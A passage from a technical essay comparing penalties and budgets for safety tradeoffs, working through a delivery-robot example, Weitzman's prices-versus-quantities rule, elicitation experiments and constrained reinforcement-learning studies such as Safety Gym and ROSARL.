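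For mild side effects, the methods clearly disagree, and there are reasons to doubt both figures. Nobody in the choice experiment saw a treatment with more than a 10% chance of mild side effects, so the figure of 50.8 assumes that people would mind each further point as much as each point between 5% and 10%. The threshold technique's questions started at 5%, which may have anchored people to a low figure, and anyone who accepted the highest risk on offer had to type in their own maximum. Veldwijk and colleagues also suggest that people judged mild side effects more strictly when those were the only risk that changed than when they weighed them against more serious ones.

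More people found the choice experiment easy to understand than the threshold technique (71.7% vs. 64.7%), even though it had more questions. Slightly more also found it easy to answer (59.8% vs. 55.6%). Whichello and colleagues had already found that patients rated a choice experiment easier than swing weighting. In both surveys, people seem to have preferred choosing between complete options to the alternative, which was either giving points (swing weighting) or repeating one comparison with a changing risk (the threshold technique).

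Whether people refused all risk also depended on the method. In the threshold technique, 27 people would accept no increase in any of the three risks. Only 12 of them also turned down every treatment in the choice experiment, while the other 15 accepted at least one.

Averages can hide disagreement between methods. In *Means Can Be Deceiving*, Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026) surveyed 249 people about devices for treating narrowed arteries. They estimated how much additional risk of dying within five years people would accept for a device that made repeat procedures less likely. The average was 13.0 percentage points in the choice experiment and 13.8 in the threshold technique, but the two estimates differed by more than 2 points for 48.2% of individuals.

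Two points is only about 15% of the average, so some of these people were nearly consistent, and others may have been far off. A choice experiment also gives a rather imprecise figure for any one person, because each person makes only a few choices, so the disagreement doesn't show which of the two answers was wrong. It shows that a close match between averages is weak evidence that either method would give the right limit for a single manager.

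The order of the tasks also influenced the answers. When Sutphin and colleagues looked only at the task each person did first, the averages were 14.3 for the choice experiment and 13.7 for the threshold technique. These averages still agree, even though they come from separate groups whose answers couldn't have been influenced by the other task.

Using several such limits together can be misleading. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that patients have to accept all of a treatment's risks together, whereas the usual calculation raises one risk and holds the others fixed. In the arthritis survey, a risk at its limit roughly cancels the treatment's whole benefit. A treatment that reached all three limits at once would need about three times the benefit to be acceptable, yet someone who checked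 each limit separately would approve it.

### What else differed between the methods

None of these experiments changed only the question asked. In Wallenius's study, the methods also differed in how the computer picked the next plan. E-NAUTILUS sets the number of rounds in advance, which may be why its users felt they needed fewer rounds even though many completed more. In Málaga, each method had its own session, so anything unusual about one session could be mistaken for an effect of the method. If everyone uses every method, the groups don't differ, but the order may then matter, as it did for Sutphin and colleagues.

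Researchers have also often tested methods they helped to develop. Lotfi did so with aspiration levels, and members of the Málaga team had developed both NIMBUS and E-NAUTILUS, while the reference point method came from Wierzbicki. The results may still be right, but developers tend to know how to explain and display their own method well. Veldwijk and colleagues mention a similar problem. Researchers have detailed guidelines for designing choice experiments but none yet for the threshold technique, so the choice questions may have been clearer only because they were better designed.

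Most of the participants in the laboratory experiments were students, who didn't have to live with the result. Afsar and colleagues acknowledge that students may not care much about the problem and would like responses from real decision makers. The medical samples are larger, but those participants were answering questions about hypothetical treatments.

A cleaner experiment would be easy to run with the delivery robot. One group would move a slider labelled "points per collision" and another a slider labelled "most collisions allowed". After each move, both groups would see the resulting robot described in the same way. On the frontier $40\sqrt{c}$, a weight of 10 points per collision and a limit of 4 collisions lead to the same robot, so neither group could reach a better robot than the other. Any difference between the groups in the time people took, or in the robots they ended up with,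 would come from which quantity they were asked to set. A week later, the researchers could show everyone several robots from the frontier and ask whether they wanted to switch.

The existing results are much harder to interpret. In the table, "consistency" includes whether two methods give the same answer, and "endorsement" includes satisfaction with the solution.

| Study | What people did | Meaning of "easier" | Result |
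|---|---|---|---|
| Wallenius | Stated rates, relaxed levels, or used trial and error | Endorsement | Trial and error did at least as well as the others |
| Buchanan | Used three interactive methods | Mainly effort and endorsement | Preferences among the methods varied significantly |
| Angur and Lotfi | Set aspiration levels or judged complete options | Consistency | Levels may predict preferences better |
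| Buchanan and Corner | Answered yes or no to tradeoffs, or searched freely | Consistency | The starting point had a significant effect only with the tradeoff questions |
| Korhonen and colleagues | Set aspiration levels (no comparison group) | Consistency | 32% and 18% contradicted an earlier choice |
| Afsar and colleagues | Set levels for every goal, sorted goals, or chose among improvements | Effort and endorsement | Setting levels for every goal took the most work and satisfied people least |
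| Veldwijk and colleagues | Chose between treatments, with several features or one risk changing | Effort and consistency | More people found the choice experiment easy to understand; the limits overlapped for two of three risks |
| Sutphin and colleagues | Did a choice experiment and the threshold technique | Consistency | The averages agreed, but about half of individuals differed by more than 2 points |

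## How much does a mistaken weight or threshold change the outcome?

The experiments so far show how people answer, but they don't measure how much a wrong answer changes the outcome. On the frontier $40\sqrt{c}$, a penalty of 10 points per collision and a budget of 4 collisions produce the same delivery robot. But if a manager misjudges the penalty by a factor of two, the number of collisions ends up much further from 4 than if they misjudge the budget by the same factor. If the robot later improves, though, a correct penalty can stay correct even when the budget has to change.

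### Doubling and halving

Suppose each collision really does 10 points of harm. A robot with $c$ collisions per 1,000 deliveries then has a net value of

$$40\sqrt{c} - 10c = 40 - 10\,(\sqrt{c} - 2)^2.$$

The best robot has 4 collisions and a net value of 40. The last term is the amount the company loses if it runs a different robot.

| What the manager states | Collisions | Net value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
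| Correct weight (10) or threshold (4) | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Double the correct weight (20) | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Half the correct weight (5) | 16 | 0 | 40 |
| Half the correct threshold (2) | 2 | 36.6 | 3.4 |
| Double the correct threshold (8) | 8 | 33.1 | 6.9 |

The robot's collisions are $400/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the weight, so a weight that is wrong by a factor of two makes collisions wrong by a factor of four, while a budget that is wrong by a factor of two makes them wrong by only a factor of two. A manager whose weights are typically off by a factor of two therefore does about as well as one whose budgets are off by a factor of four. Two elicitation methods sometimes give exchange rates that differ by a factor of three, and the resulting robots' collisions then differ by a factor of nine.

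Mistakes that are too lenient lose more points than mistakes that are too strict. A manager who is too strict can lose at most 40 points, because at worst the robot stays parked. The loss from leniency has no such limit, and a budget of 100 collisions would lose 640 points. Someone deciding between two figures usually risks less with the stricter one.

### Nearly straight frontiers

How much the response magnifies a mistake depends on the frontier. Take the family $R(c) = k c^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The agent accepts more collisions until the next one earns only as much as the penalty:

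$$a k c^{a-1} = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \left(\frac{ak}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

Collisions are proportional to the penalty raised to the power $-1/(1-a)$. For the delivery robot, $a$ is 0.5, so the power is −2. As $a$ approaches 1, the frontier approaches a straight line and the size of the power grows without limit. In the table below, $k$ differs by row so that the correct penalty is always 10 and the correct budget is always 4.

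| Exponent $a$ | Weight of 20 | Weight of 5 | Budget of 2 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 collisions, loses 8.6 | 9.5 collisions, loses 17.3 | loses 5.9 | loses 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 collision, loses 10 | 16 collisions, loses 40 | loses 3.4 | loses 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 collisions, loses 8.1 | 128 collisions, loses 490 | loses 1.3 | loses 2.9 |

A straighter frontier makes a halved weight disastrous but a mistaken budget less harmful. When the frontier is nearly straight, each collision near the best point adds almost exactly enough reward to offset its harm, so a few more or fewer hardly matter.

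A frontier can also contain a straight segment, like the one between the slow robot (1 collision, 40 points) and the fast one (9 collisions, 120 points). The fast robot earns 10 more points per extra collision, so the choice jumps from one end of the segment to the other as the penalty crosses 10. No penalty makes a point between them the single best choice. But the weight barely matters at the slow robot's corner, where any penalty between 10 and 40 leads to the same choice, because going from parked to slow earns 40 points for one collision.

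The patrolling agent that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe has the same problem. It earns 1 point for each step in a central area and a weighted reward for each step in either of two other regions. If both weights are just below 1, the agent spends half its time in the central area, the most the map allows. If one weight rises just above 1 and the other doesn't, the agent moves into the region with the higher weight and never leaves. Trained agents can be this sensitive too. When Achiam and colleagues raised a penalty from 1 to 5, their agent went from accumulating violations to earning no reward.

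A large change in behaviour can still cause only a small loss. The robot chosen under a mistaken penalty must score at least as well under that penalty as the robot that is best under the true one, so the loss is at most the error in the penalty times the change in collisions. Suppose the true penalty is 10.1 points per collision and the manager says 9.9. She gets the fast robot, with 9 collisions, instead of the slow one, with 1, but the company loses only 0.8 points because the two robots are almost equally good under the true penalty. The ninefold increase in collisions still matters to a regulator, or anyone else who cares about collisions for a reason that the 10.1 leaves out.

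### When the robot improves

Now suppose an upgrade doubles the reward at every level of risk, so that the frontier becomes $80\sqrt{c}$, and nobody revises the manager's penalty or budget. With a penalty of 10, the robot moves to 16 collisions and a net value of 160, which is the best available. With the old budget of 4, the net value is only 120. Even a quite inaccurate penalty, anywhere from 6.7 to 20, would do at least as well as the budget that was correct before the upgrade.

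If the upgrade instead halves the frontier to $20\sqrt{c}$, the penalty leads to 1 collision and a net value of 10. Under the old budget, the robot uses all 4 allowed collisions, and the net value is zero.

If the weight on collisions stays fixed, making the robot safer can lead to more collisions, which some managers won't expect. Suppose engineers improve the robot so that it can earn any given reward with half as many collisions. It could now earn its old 80 points with 2 collisions instead of 4. But a penalty of 10 points per collision now leads it to drive harder, earning 160 points with 8 collisions. By the stated values this is right, since the net value rises from 40 to 80. A company that paid for the upgrade to reduce collisions may disagree, which would suggest that 10 points per collision never fully described what it wanted.

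### Weitzman's rule

The robot's weight copes well with these changes because every collision does the same harm. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out what happens in general. A planner wants a firm to produce something useful, such as cleaner air. The planner can order a quantity or announce a price per unit, in which case the firm produces until the next unit would cost more than the price. If the planner knows the costs and benefits exactly, both instruments give the same result. Weitzman assumes that the planner is unsure of the firm's costs, while the firm eventually discovers them. The expected advantage of the price over the quantity is then approximately

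$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}.$$

$C''$ is how fast the cost of one more unit rises, and $B''$, which is negative or zero, is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes. $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in the planner's estimate of the cost of one more unit. The price does better than the quantity if $C''$ is larger than $-B''$, and worse if $C''$ is smaller.

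In the robot example, the designer corresponds to the planner, the agent to the firm, and safety to the product. The firm's production cost corresponds to the reward the agent gives up for safety. As collisions increase, $C''$ is how fast the reward from an extra collision shrinks, and $-B''$ is how fast the harm from an extra collision grows.

Suppose an extra collision earns $\varepsilon$ more points than the designer expected. The number of collisions stays the same under a budget, but under a penalty it rises by $\varepsilon/C''$, at which point the reward for one more collision has fallen back to the penalty. The ideal rise is $\varepsilon/(C'' - B'')$, which is smaller if each further collision does more harm than the last. If harm per collision is constant, $B''$ is zero and the penalty gives the ideal response. If the harm from each further collision grows faster than the reward for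 it shrinks, the penalty overshoots the ideal by more than the budget undershoots it.

For the robot at 4 collisions, $B''$ is 0 and $C''$ is 1.25. Doubling the frontier raises the reward from an extra collision there from 10 points to 20, an error of 10, so the formula gives an advantage of $100/2.5 = 40$ points. That is the difference between 160 and 120. (The match is exact only because of this frontier's shape.)

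The result reverses when harm rises steeply. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Suppose the company's only concern is a city fine of 30 points for each collision after the fourth, and the frontier could be either $50\sqrt{c}$ or $30\sqrt{c}$. Four collisions is best in both cases, so a budget of 4 is right either way, but the correct penalty is 12.5 in the first case and 7.5 in the second. If the manager sets the penalty at 12.5 and the frontier is the lower one, the robot has 1.4 collisions and earns 36 points instead of 60. If she sets it at 7.5 and the frontier is the higher one, the robot has 11 collisions and loses more points to fines than it earns.

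A stable weight therefore has an advantage only while harm is roughly proportional to the number of collisions. Otherwise, the right weight depends on the frontier, just as the right threshold does. Weitzman similarly points out that planners in principle need "exactly the same information" to set the right price as to set the right quantity.

He also considers what happens if harms and benefits move together. On a busy shopping day, the robot might earn twice as much for the same risks, and crowded pavements might double the harm from each collision. The best number of collisions is still 4, for a net value of 80. A penalty fixed at 10 would lead to 16 collisions and a net value of zero, because the robot would take more risks when each collision does more harm.

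Weitzman was writing about planners and firms, so using his rule to decide what to ask a designer is an inference, and the rule covers only some of the mistakes a designer can make. His formula concerns ignorance of costs, which for the robot means ignorance of the frontier. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the comparison because it damages both instruments equally. A manager who knows the frontier but thinks a collision does 5 points of harm instead of 10 will ask for a penalty of 5 or a budget of 16, and both produce the same bad robot. The formula doesn't apply to someone whose stated weight and stated budget contradict each other, as they may if one question anchors her more than the other. The doubling and halving calculations are the better guide for her.

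Under both approaches, weights are dangerous when the frontier is nearly straight. When $C''$ is close to zero, Weitzman writes, "the smallest miscalculation" by the planner leads to far too much or far too little output. He concludes that prices can be disastrous more often than quantities, so cautious planners may prefer quantities. But the choice between them hardly matters if a planner can watch the results and adjust continually. A designer is close to that position when a robot can easily be retrained in simulation, but not once robots are on the street.

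### A comfort limit in unfamiliar buildings

In a recent test with simulated buildings, a hard limit worked better than a penalty. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared two versions of a controller that sets heating and ventilation every five minutes. Both versions predict the next temperature in each zone and look for the cheapest action. One cannot choose an action that takes a zone outside its comfort band, and the other is penalised for each degree outside. The controllers' scores combine discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. The table shows how much worse the penalty version scored.

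| Weight on each degree outside the band | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | same | same |
| 10,000 | 0.2% better | 3.9% worse |
| 3,000 | 7.5% worse | 379% worse |
| 1,000 | 1,573% worse | about 5,600% worse |

Discomfort starts at the edge of the comfort band, so the tradeoff has a corner there, like the one at the slow robot. Any weight above the limit's shadow price keeps the temperature at the edge, and making that weight ten times larger changes nothing. With a weight below the shadow price, the controller saves energy by letting people get too cold or too hot. The weight of 10,000 was the best in training but too low for some new buildings, where keeping people comfortable took more energy. The penalty version scored 11.6% worse than the hard limit in Phoenix and the same as it in Atlanta and Denver.

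The limit did better than the penalty because the scoring rule valued comfort at 3.9 times its shadow price in the training scenarios. Chen and colleagues then rescored the same runs with lower values for comfort. Once the value fell below the shadow price, a suitable penalty did better than the limit, by 1.8% at a tenth of the original value and by 28% at a hundredth. Enforcing a comfort band is wasteful when people hardly mind leaving it. These results come from one simulator and a controller that plans a single step ahead, but they fit what Weitzman's argument predicts when harm starts rising much faster past a certain point.

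### Limits that are impossible or idle

Any penalty, even a badly chosen one, leaves the agent with some best policy, but there may be no policy that meets a given set of limits. For example, if the manager demands at least 100 points and at most 4 collisions, no robot on the frontier qualifies, and the result depends on how the training algorithm handles limits that can't all be met.

Many algorithms enforce a limit by raising a penalty while the agent breaks the limit and lowering the penalty when the agent is well within it. If no policy can meet the limit, the penalty never settles. Paternain and colleagues note that the multiplier, which sets the size of the penalty, is then infinite, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a warning. But a manager who sees a growing penalty can't tell from that alone whether the limit is too strict or the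 agent needs more training. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes badly designed constraints from policies that haven't been trained well enough. In its example of emergency braking, a learned policy's next position is still allowed at first, but the policy later enters the forbidden region.

Some algorithms have a fallback for limits they can't meet. When Chen and colleagues' controller can't keep every zone comfortable, for instance while a building warms up, it first makes the violation as small as possible and only then considers cost. This amounts to putting an infinite weight on the limit, which makes sense if the limit is important and the difficulty is temporary. But if the manager simply guessed too low a limit, the controller gives up any amount of reward to get closer to that mistaken limit.

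*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses a gentler method for forecasting models that must keep their error below a limit at every future time step. It loosens each limit, subject to a penalty, until the gain from loosening it further equals the added penalty. If the robot's manager sets a budget of 1 collision and the penalty for exceeding it by $\zeta$ collisions is $\zeta^2$ points, the budget rises to 5.3 collisions. If the penalty is $5\zeta^2$ points, the budget rises to 2.3. As with any soft threshold, someone has to choose the size of the penalty as well as the budget.

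A limit can also be too loose to have any effect. Suppose that beyond 25 collisions, crashes delay the robot so much that its reward stops rising. The robot then has 25 collisions and a net value of −50 with a budget of 30 or no budget at all, so correcting the budget from 300 to 30 would change nothing. A penalty can likewise be too small to have any effect. The 25th collision earns the robot 4 points, so a penalty below 4 per collision doesn't change its behavior. In either case, the manager may believe she has dealt with safety when her number did not affect the result.

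A limit that has no effect now may start to matter later. If this year's robot can't physically have more than 3 collisions, nobody will object to a budget of 4. But the same budget will restrict next year's faster model, and nobody will have considered how much performance that sacrifices.

### Several limits at once

Several limits may be impossible to meet together even if each can be met alone. The patrolling agent could spend 60% of its time in either region, but not in both. Relaxing one limit may also have no effect because another is already more restrictive. If a noise limit keeps the robot so slow that it has 3 collisions, raising the collision budget from 4 to 8 makes no difference.

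When an action causes several harms, their penalties add up, but only the tightest limit has any effect. Suppose driving fast enough to cause one more collision also creates noise that does 5 points of harm. The penalties for collisions and noise then total 15 points, and the robot settles at 1.8 collisions, which is best if both figures are right. A manager who sets each limit by considering one harm at a time would allow 4 collisions when considering collisions and 16 when considering noise. The robot then has 4 collisions and scores 6.7 points less than the best outcome. Errors in weights also add up if she overstates both harms, while an error in a limit that doesn't bind is harmless. Ramirez and colleagues add that designers have to choose several penalty coefficients jointly, which makes tuning harder.

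A company may also set the same limit in several places. Suppose the frontier is $20\sqrt{c}$ in one district and $60\sqrt{c}$ in another. A budget of 4 collisions in each gives a total net value of 80. A penalty of 10 per collision in both districts leads to 1 collision in the first and 9 in the second, for a total net value of 100. Weitzman finds that this effect favours prices when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, since each adjusts to its own circumstances. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the analysis to regulators who affect one another, such as neighbouring states with shared pollution. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still compare how fast its own benefits and costs change.

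The company could get most of this advantage without a weight by pooling the two budgets. With 8 collisions to share, it would use 0.8 in the first district and 7.2 in the second, for a net value of 98.9. The total is the same as with separate budgets, but people in the second district suffer nine tenths of the collisions.

Pooling also assumes that a collision in one district is equivalent to a collision in another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can work better than limits firms can trade with each other when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the trading ratio reflects the expected benefit of each good. When the benefits are independent, tradable limits are never the best of the three instruments (prices, fixed limits and tradable limits). If the harm in each district grows steeply with the number of collisions there, having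 few collisions in the first district does not reduce the harm to people in the second, and the company should keep the budgets separate or use a penalty.

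## What happens when reinforcement-learning designers choose penalties and budgets?

The robot manager could see the frontier when she chose her numbers, but researchers who train agents in simulators have to choose a penalty or a budget before they know the frontier. Their papers report what the agent then did, but rarely how the researchers chose the number. There is therefore plenty of evidence about how agents respond to penalties and budgets, and very little about how well people choose them.

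### Three penalties for one ant

The early case for budgets rests partly on an experiment by Achiam and colleagues. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, earns reward for running in a wide circle. Part of the circle lies outside a safe region, and the ant's safety cost rises when it goes there. The researchers trained some ants with their own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, which takes a cost budget, and others with fixed penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50.

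With a penalty coefficient of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred "massive constraint costs". With a coefficient of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn reward. With a budget, the ant earned reward and kept its cost close to the limit.

The experiment tested no coefficient between 1, which produced a reckless ant, and 5, which produced a useless one. A coefficient of 2 or 3 might have worked well, so the results don't show how easily a designer could pick a bad one. The useless ant may also reflect a failure of training rather than a bad coefficient. An ant that can barely walk incurs penalties for straying before it has learned to gain rewards, and the easiest way to avoid them is to stand still. It may never discover that running inside the safe region would score better, even with a coefficient of 5.

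Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued more broadly for constraints over fixed penalties in 2019, when they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Suppose a self-driving taxi earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the taxi profits from driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the taxi meets that rate. Ramirez and colleagues make a similar case for deep learning in general.

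The taxi example is persuasive because it assumes that the fine is too low and the maximum collision rate is right. If the fine matched the harm, the extra collisions would be a tradeoff the designer had accepted. The algorithm would also enforce a maximum collision rate that was only a guess.

### The same hole at a different price

A penalty coefficient also depends on how the designer scored the cost. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, trained an agent to explore a small grid as evenly as possible while avoiding four holes in the middle. The cost was 50 in a hole and −0.001 anywhere else, and its average was not supposed to exceed zero. They tested penalty coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.01.

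They then lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2 and tested coefficients about 25 times as large, from 0.013 to 0.25. They report that the agent needed the larger coefficients to achieve similar results. The grid and the holes were the same, so a designer who kept the old coefficient would have unintentionally weakened the protection against holes. The plots for the lower cost cover only the larger coefficients, so they don't show how much worse the old ones would have done. People adjust weights too little when an attribute's range changes, and designers could easily make the same mistake here.

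The limit changed its meaning too, although it was zero both times. When a hole costs 50, the average cost stays at or below zero only if the agent spends no more than about one step in 50,000 in a hole, compared with one in 2,000 when a hole costs 2. A budget avoids this problem only if its unit means something on its own, as a count of collisions does.

Wolf and colleagues apply no penalty until the agent exceeds the limit, then penalise the square of the excess. In the grid, they tried coefficients from 0.005 to 100. Once the coefficient was large enough for the agent to meet the limit, raising it further hardly changed how well the agent explored. But training took longer, increasing from about 2,200 rounds with the smallest coefficient to 10,000 with the largest. They found a similar pattern with coefficients from 10 to 200 when the agent had to swing up a pole on a moving cart.

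The delivery robot shows why the two kinds of penalty behave so differently. On the frontier $40\sqrt{c}$, the number of collisions per 1,000 deliveries would be:

| Coefficient | Penalty on every collision | Squared penalty on the excess over 4 collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.05 |

With an ordinary penalty, the designer has to get the coefficient right, whereas with the squared penalty it only has to be large enough, because raising the coefficient moves the robot toward 4 collisions instead of toward zero. But the designer had to supply the 4, so the squared penalty makes the coefficient easier to choose only for someone who has already decided how many collisions are acceptable.

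### Where benchmark budgets come from

Researchers compare algorithms on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and these tasks need budgets too. Belouadah and colleagues used a budget of 25 for all nine of their tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, and did not explain the choice in the main text of their paper. Other researchers have also used 25, and some of them trace it to the 2019 work of Ray and colleagues.

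The same budget means different things in different tasks. In the running tasks, each step in which a robot exceeds a speed limit adds 1 to the total counted against the budget. In the navigation tasks, hitting obstacles or entering unsafe areas adds to the total. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each violation adds 1, a budget of 25 allows violations in 2.5% of steps. At that rate, a delivery robot could spend 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift hitting obstacles. Nobody has proposed this for a real robot, but the example shows how little we can infer about acceptable harm from the budget alone.

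Discounting can cause further confusion because the formal definition applies the budget to discounted cost, while papers usually report the plain total for an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, 25 collisions spread evenly over 1,000 steps have a discounted cost of about 2.5. A designer who entered 25 as the budget in a program that follows the formal definition would therefore allow about 250 collisions.

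Two papers at the same 2026 conference set budgets differently. Belouadah and colleagues used 25 throughout, while Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set budgets by task difficulty and called this standard practice. Li and colleagues used budgets of 5 in three running tasks, and 20, 35 and 40 in three increasingly difficult navigation tasks. They argue that a uniform budget would be too loose to matter in the easy tasks and impossible to meet in the hard ones.

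They tested this by training agents with a budget of 20 in every task. The table shows the results for an agent that could observe the true cost. The last column is a rough shadow price, calculated from the published returns (the total reward per episode) and costs. It gives the average gain in return for each extra unit of cost, as a percentage of the higher of the two returns.

| Task | Budget set by difficulty | Return with that budget | Return with a budget of 20 | Gain per unit of cost |
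|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | 0.4% |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | 0.04% |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | 0.4% |
| Push (navigation) | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | 3.8% |
| Button (navigation) | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | 3.6% |

Li and colleagues write that the returns in Push and Button fell "to near zero", but for this agent they fell by 62% and 71%. In the running tasks, quadrupling the budget raised the return by at most 7%. The same change in a budget can therefore barely affect the return in one task but remove most of it in another, and the designer can't tell which will happen from the size of the budget alone.

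The drop in Button at a budget of 20 may be partly a training failure. Belouadah and colleagues trained the same standard algorithm on a Button task with a budget of 25, and it earned a return of 9.05, about as much as Li and colleagues' agent earned with a budget of 40. The two teams may, however, have used different versions of the task or trained for different lengths of time. A designer who sees a poor return also can't be sure whether the budget or the training caused it, and might relax a good budget when the agent only needed more training.

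Setting budgets by difficulty makes sense for a benchmark, whose purpose is to reveal differences between algorithms. A company that did the same would allow more collisions in more difficult districts. That could be right, since the robot manager's best budget also varied by district. But that budget depended on her rate of exchange, so she can't set it from difficulty alone.

### Budgets need tuning too

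An agent given a budget may exceed it or leave most of it unused. In a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, Belouadah and colleagues found that Constrained Policy Optimization had an average cost of 33.3 with a budget of 25. In a task with a hopping robot, their own algorithm earned the highest return of any that met the limit, but its average cost was only 7.1.

Constrained algorithms also have their own settings. Many start with a penalty and adjust it during training. When Achiam and colleagues started one such algorithm with a penalty of 1,000 in two simple tasks, the agent met the limit but could lose a lot of reward. Belouadah and colleagues' algorithm has a setting for how strongly it corrects violations, which they set to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. They say the best value depends on the task, though they also offer a way to set it automatically.

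An adjustable penalty may also never settle. In the grid with holes, Wolf and colleagues compared their fixed squared penalty with an algorithm that keeps adjusting its penalty. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training, 92% of the agents saved with the fixed penalty met the limit to within 0.01, but only 51% of those saved with the adjustable penalty did. A designer who deployed the last agent saved with the adjustable penalty would have had about an even chance of getting one that broke the limit. Wolf and colleagues were testing their own method, though they also tuned the competing algorithm.

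A budget on the average cost also allows some runs to exceed it. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show how a penalty can limit the share of runs that do. The agent keeps track of the cost so far. It pays nothing if a run stays within the budget $c_{\max}$, but if the run exceeds the budget, it pays $\lambda$ times the run's entire cost. At most a share $\alpha$ of runs will exceed the budget if

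$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}}{\alpha \, c_{\max}}.$$

Here $\Psi^*$ is the best average reward when the agent ignores the budget, and $\overline{\Psi}$ is the best average reward when no run may exceed it. The agent can always avoid penalties by following a policy that achieves $\overline{\Psi}$. Risking runs over the budget can add at most $\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}$ to its average reward, so the average penalty under the policy that maximizes reward minus penalties can't exceed that difference. Each run over the budget incurs a penalty of at least $\lambda c_{\max}$, which limits how often such runs can happen.

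Suppose a delivery robot could earn 160 points per batch by ignoring a limit of 4 collisions, and 60 points by never exceeding it. To guarantee that no more than 5% of batches exceed the limit, the designer could set $\lambda$ at $100 / (0.05 \times 4) = 500$ points per collision. A smaller coefficient might also work, but the designer can't tell from this formula how much smaller it could be.

The designer won't know either reward before training. In practice, Jiang and colleagues choose a starting coefficient and reduce it by 5% whenever recent runs have all stayed within the budget, until it reaches a minimum. The designer therefore has to choose the starting coefficient and the minimum as well as the budget.

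### Taking the penalty from the environment

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) object to both approaches. A penalty that is too small makes the agent unsafe, and one that is too large slows learning, so an expert has to find a new penalty for each environment. Constrained algorithms require someone to design a cost function, which can be just as hard, and the large thresholds people typically use can permit far too many violations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose calculating the penalty from the environment, so nobody has to choose it.

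They look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the other rewards are. In their theory, every run eventually ends, either safely or in an unsafe state, and an unsafe ending should bring a reward just below

$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. The diameter $D$ is the longest average time any policy takes to reach an ending. The controllability $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends safely. It is 1 if the agent's actions have fully predictable results, and gets closer to 0 the more those results depend on chance.

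Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step, with an unsafe exit one step away and its goal two steps away. If the penalty for the unsafe exit is only 1 point, the agent takes it, because this ends the run sooner. The agent heads for the goal only if the penalty is more than 2 points, and the formula gives exactly −2. If the longest route took 30 steps, it would give −30, and if controllability were also only 0.5, it would give −60.

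The agent can't observe $D$ and $C$ directly, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it estimate the penalty from the rewards it has received and its predictions of future reward. They tested this in a version of a Safety Gym task where a simulated robot must reach a goal and hitting a hazard ends the run. The robot failed much less often than robots trained with constrained algorithms, but it also earned less reward.

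The constrained algorithms were tested with a budget of zero, which had worked best of the values tried, and with the usual budget of 25. If a collision costs 1 and ends the run, no run can cost more than 1, so a budget of 25 has no effect. The objection to large thresholds is valid here, since someone who copied the usual number would have set no limit. But the constrained algorithms still failed often with a budget of zero, so large thresholds weren't the only problem.

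The method always puts safety first, so the designer doesn't have to state how much a collision is worth. People with protected values take the same position, which for the delivery robot would mean staying parked. The theory rules out staying parked because every run has to end, but many real tasks let an agent do nothing. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried the original version of the task, in which the robot carries on after hitting a hazard, their method still reduced violations, but the robot struggled to earn reward.

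The formula also doesn't account for how serious the harm is. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby. They suggest that future work could give different unsafe states different weights, which would require someone to choose those weights.

### How people write rewards

The most direct evidence about designers comes from research on reward functions, the formulas that set how many points an agent receives, which usually include penalties for harm. Booth and colleagues surveyed reinforcement-learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the respondents, 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal and led to behaviour they hadn't intended.

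They also watched experts design rewards for a simple task. The experts tended to judge how good or bad each situation was on its own, but an agent maximises its total reward over time. This led some of them to write rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. For example, the delivery robot might get 1 point for each second of progress and −50 for a collision. Ten minutes of progress would then earn 600 points, enough to offset 12 collisions, even though the penalty might look suitably cautious.

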